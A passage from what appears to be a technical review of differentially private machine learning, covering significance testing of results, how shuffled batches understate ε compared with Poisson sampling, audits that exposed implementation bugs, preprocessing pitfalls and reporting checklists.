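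The same test applies to the linear benchmarks, although their variation between runs may be quite different. In 2019, AMP led DP-SGD by 0.6 points on Adult at ε = 0.1 over ten runs, which is significant only if the standard deviation was below about 0.64 points. DP-SGD's 0.24-point lead in 2023, when its search did not count towards ε, is significant only if the standard deviation was below about 0.26 points.

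This test accounts only for the randomness of training. A method can be reliably better on one test set and worse on other data, as the fine-tuning results on Caltech 256 show. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend a paired t-test, which suits results paired by dataset. Pairing unrelated runs on the same dataset has no benefit, and with three runs it raises the threshold for t from 2.78 to 4.30.

### Shuffled batches and the stated ε

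Accuracy comparisons also assume that the stated ε is right, but it may be wrong for DP-SGD runs that shuffle the data and report the ε for Poisson sampling. Programs shuffle because loading random records from a large dataset is slow and hardware runs faster on batches of a fixed size.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares Poisson sampling with shuffling for a single pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, ε is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and above 10.99 under shuffling. Processing the records in a fixed order gives an ε of about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling.

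The gap arises because the other records can reveal which batch holds the target record. Suppose that, along some direction, every other record has a clipped gradient of −1 and the target has +1. Every shuffled batch of b records then sums to −b, except the target's batch, which sums to −b + 2. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, that difference is four standard deviations of the noise. Under Poisson sampling, the other records enter batches independently of the target, so they reveal nothing about which batch holds it.

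Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured leakage at 101 combinations of settings from published image and language models. About two thirds showed a substantial gap. Of the four examples in the table, the first two use settings from De and colleagues, and the last two are language tasks.

| Task | Noise multiplier | Stated ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
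| CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The CIFAR-10 run used large batches and much more noise, so its stated ε was nearly right. These measurements assume an attacker who controls every gradient in the dataset, and differential privacy is supposed to withstand such an attacker. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε never exceeded the stated ε. When the attacker could also insert one gradient per batch, real training runs with a stated ε of 1 had a measured ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

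Correct privacy accounting also changes how shuffling and Poisson sampling compare on accuracy. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict clicks on about 37 million advertising records. The two methods had similar accuracy at equal noise. When shuffling used more noise to account for its higher privacy loss, it was less accurate than Poisson sampling at small ε but slightly more accurate at large ε. They made Poisson sampling practical by capping the batch size and filling smaller batches with dummy records of zero weight.

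*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that shuffling remains common. Output perturbation, objective perturbation and full-batch gradient descent do not rely on random sampling for their privacy, so at small budgets, analyzing shuffled batches as if they were Poisson-sampled gives an unfair advantage only to DP-SGD with small batches.

### Errors in code and preprocessing

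Even if a method's privacy proof is correct, its code may contain a mistake. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested backpropagation clipping, whose public code reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at a stated ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and 100,000 more on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the extra image whenever its loss on that image was below a threshold.

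The guess was "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained on the image and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.23. After allowing for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the true ε was above 2.79. Training about 1,000 models, which takes eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the stated ε of 0.21.

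The code divided each record's gradient by the batch size before clipping, then divided the sensitivity by the batch size again. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Wu and colleagues' regularised runs contained a related error.

Newer audits detect smaller errors. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), one method detected a true ε of 1.57 when the stated ε was 1.27, while older methods missed a true ε of 2.17. But an audit gives only a lower bound on the leakage, so passing one does not prove that the stated ε is correct. Bao and Bindschaedler's own membership-inference attacks did no better than guessing at any ε from 0.1 to 8.

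Published accuracy and privacy results can both fail to reproduce. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024) examines six public implementations of PATE-GAN, a private generator of synthetic data, including three by its inventors. None matched the published utility, with average shortfalls of 25% to 77%, and all six leaked more private information than they should have.

Preprocessing can break the privacy guarantee. Suppose a program divides each column by its largest value, and one person's income is ten times the next highest. Removing that person multiplies everyone else's scaled income by ten, which the training proof does not cover. Duplicating records from a rare class also weakens the guarantee, as repeated text does for VaultGemma. *Statistical Privacy Guarantees of Machine Learning Preprocessing Techniques* (2021) reports higher measured leakage after such resampling.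 *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) proves that a guarantee can still hold if one record changes the preprocessing only slightly, but the analysis has to include that effect.

### Reporting standards

Bao and Bindschaedler propose a checklist for papers on private learning. To show that a gain generalises, authors should test several datasets, network designs and privacy budgets, both from scratch and with pretraining where possible, and try combining the method with others. To show that it is reliable, they should:

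- release their code;
- report the mean and spread of several runs;
- test whether the improvement is statistically significant;
- account for the hyperparameter search;
- remove parts of the method one at a time to find which part produces the gain.

This list barely covers whether ε itself is correct. In their practitioner guide, Ponomareva and colleagues ask authors to state what counts as one record, which definition of neighbours they use, which uses of the data the guarantee covers, and whether the batches are sampled as the privacy accounting assumes. *Principled Evaluation of Differentially Private Algorithms using DPBench* (2015) had already required the budget to cover every computation on the data, including cleaning and choosing parameters.

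Tramèr and colleagues recommend routine audits and published algorithms that closely match the code. They also suggest checking that the gradient sum or average a program computes for a batch is never longer than the batch size times the stated sensitivity. The faulty MNIST code failed this check.
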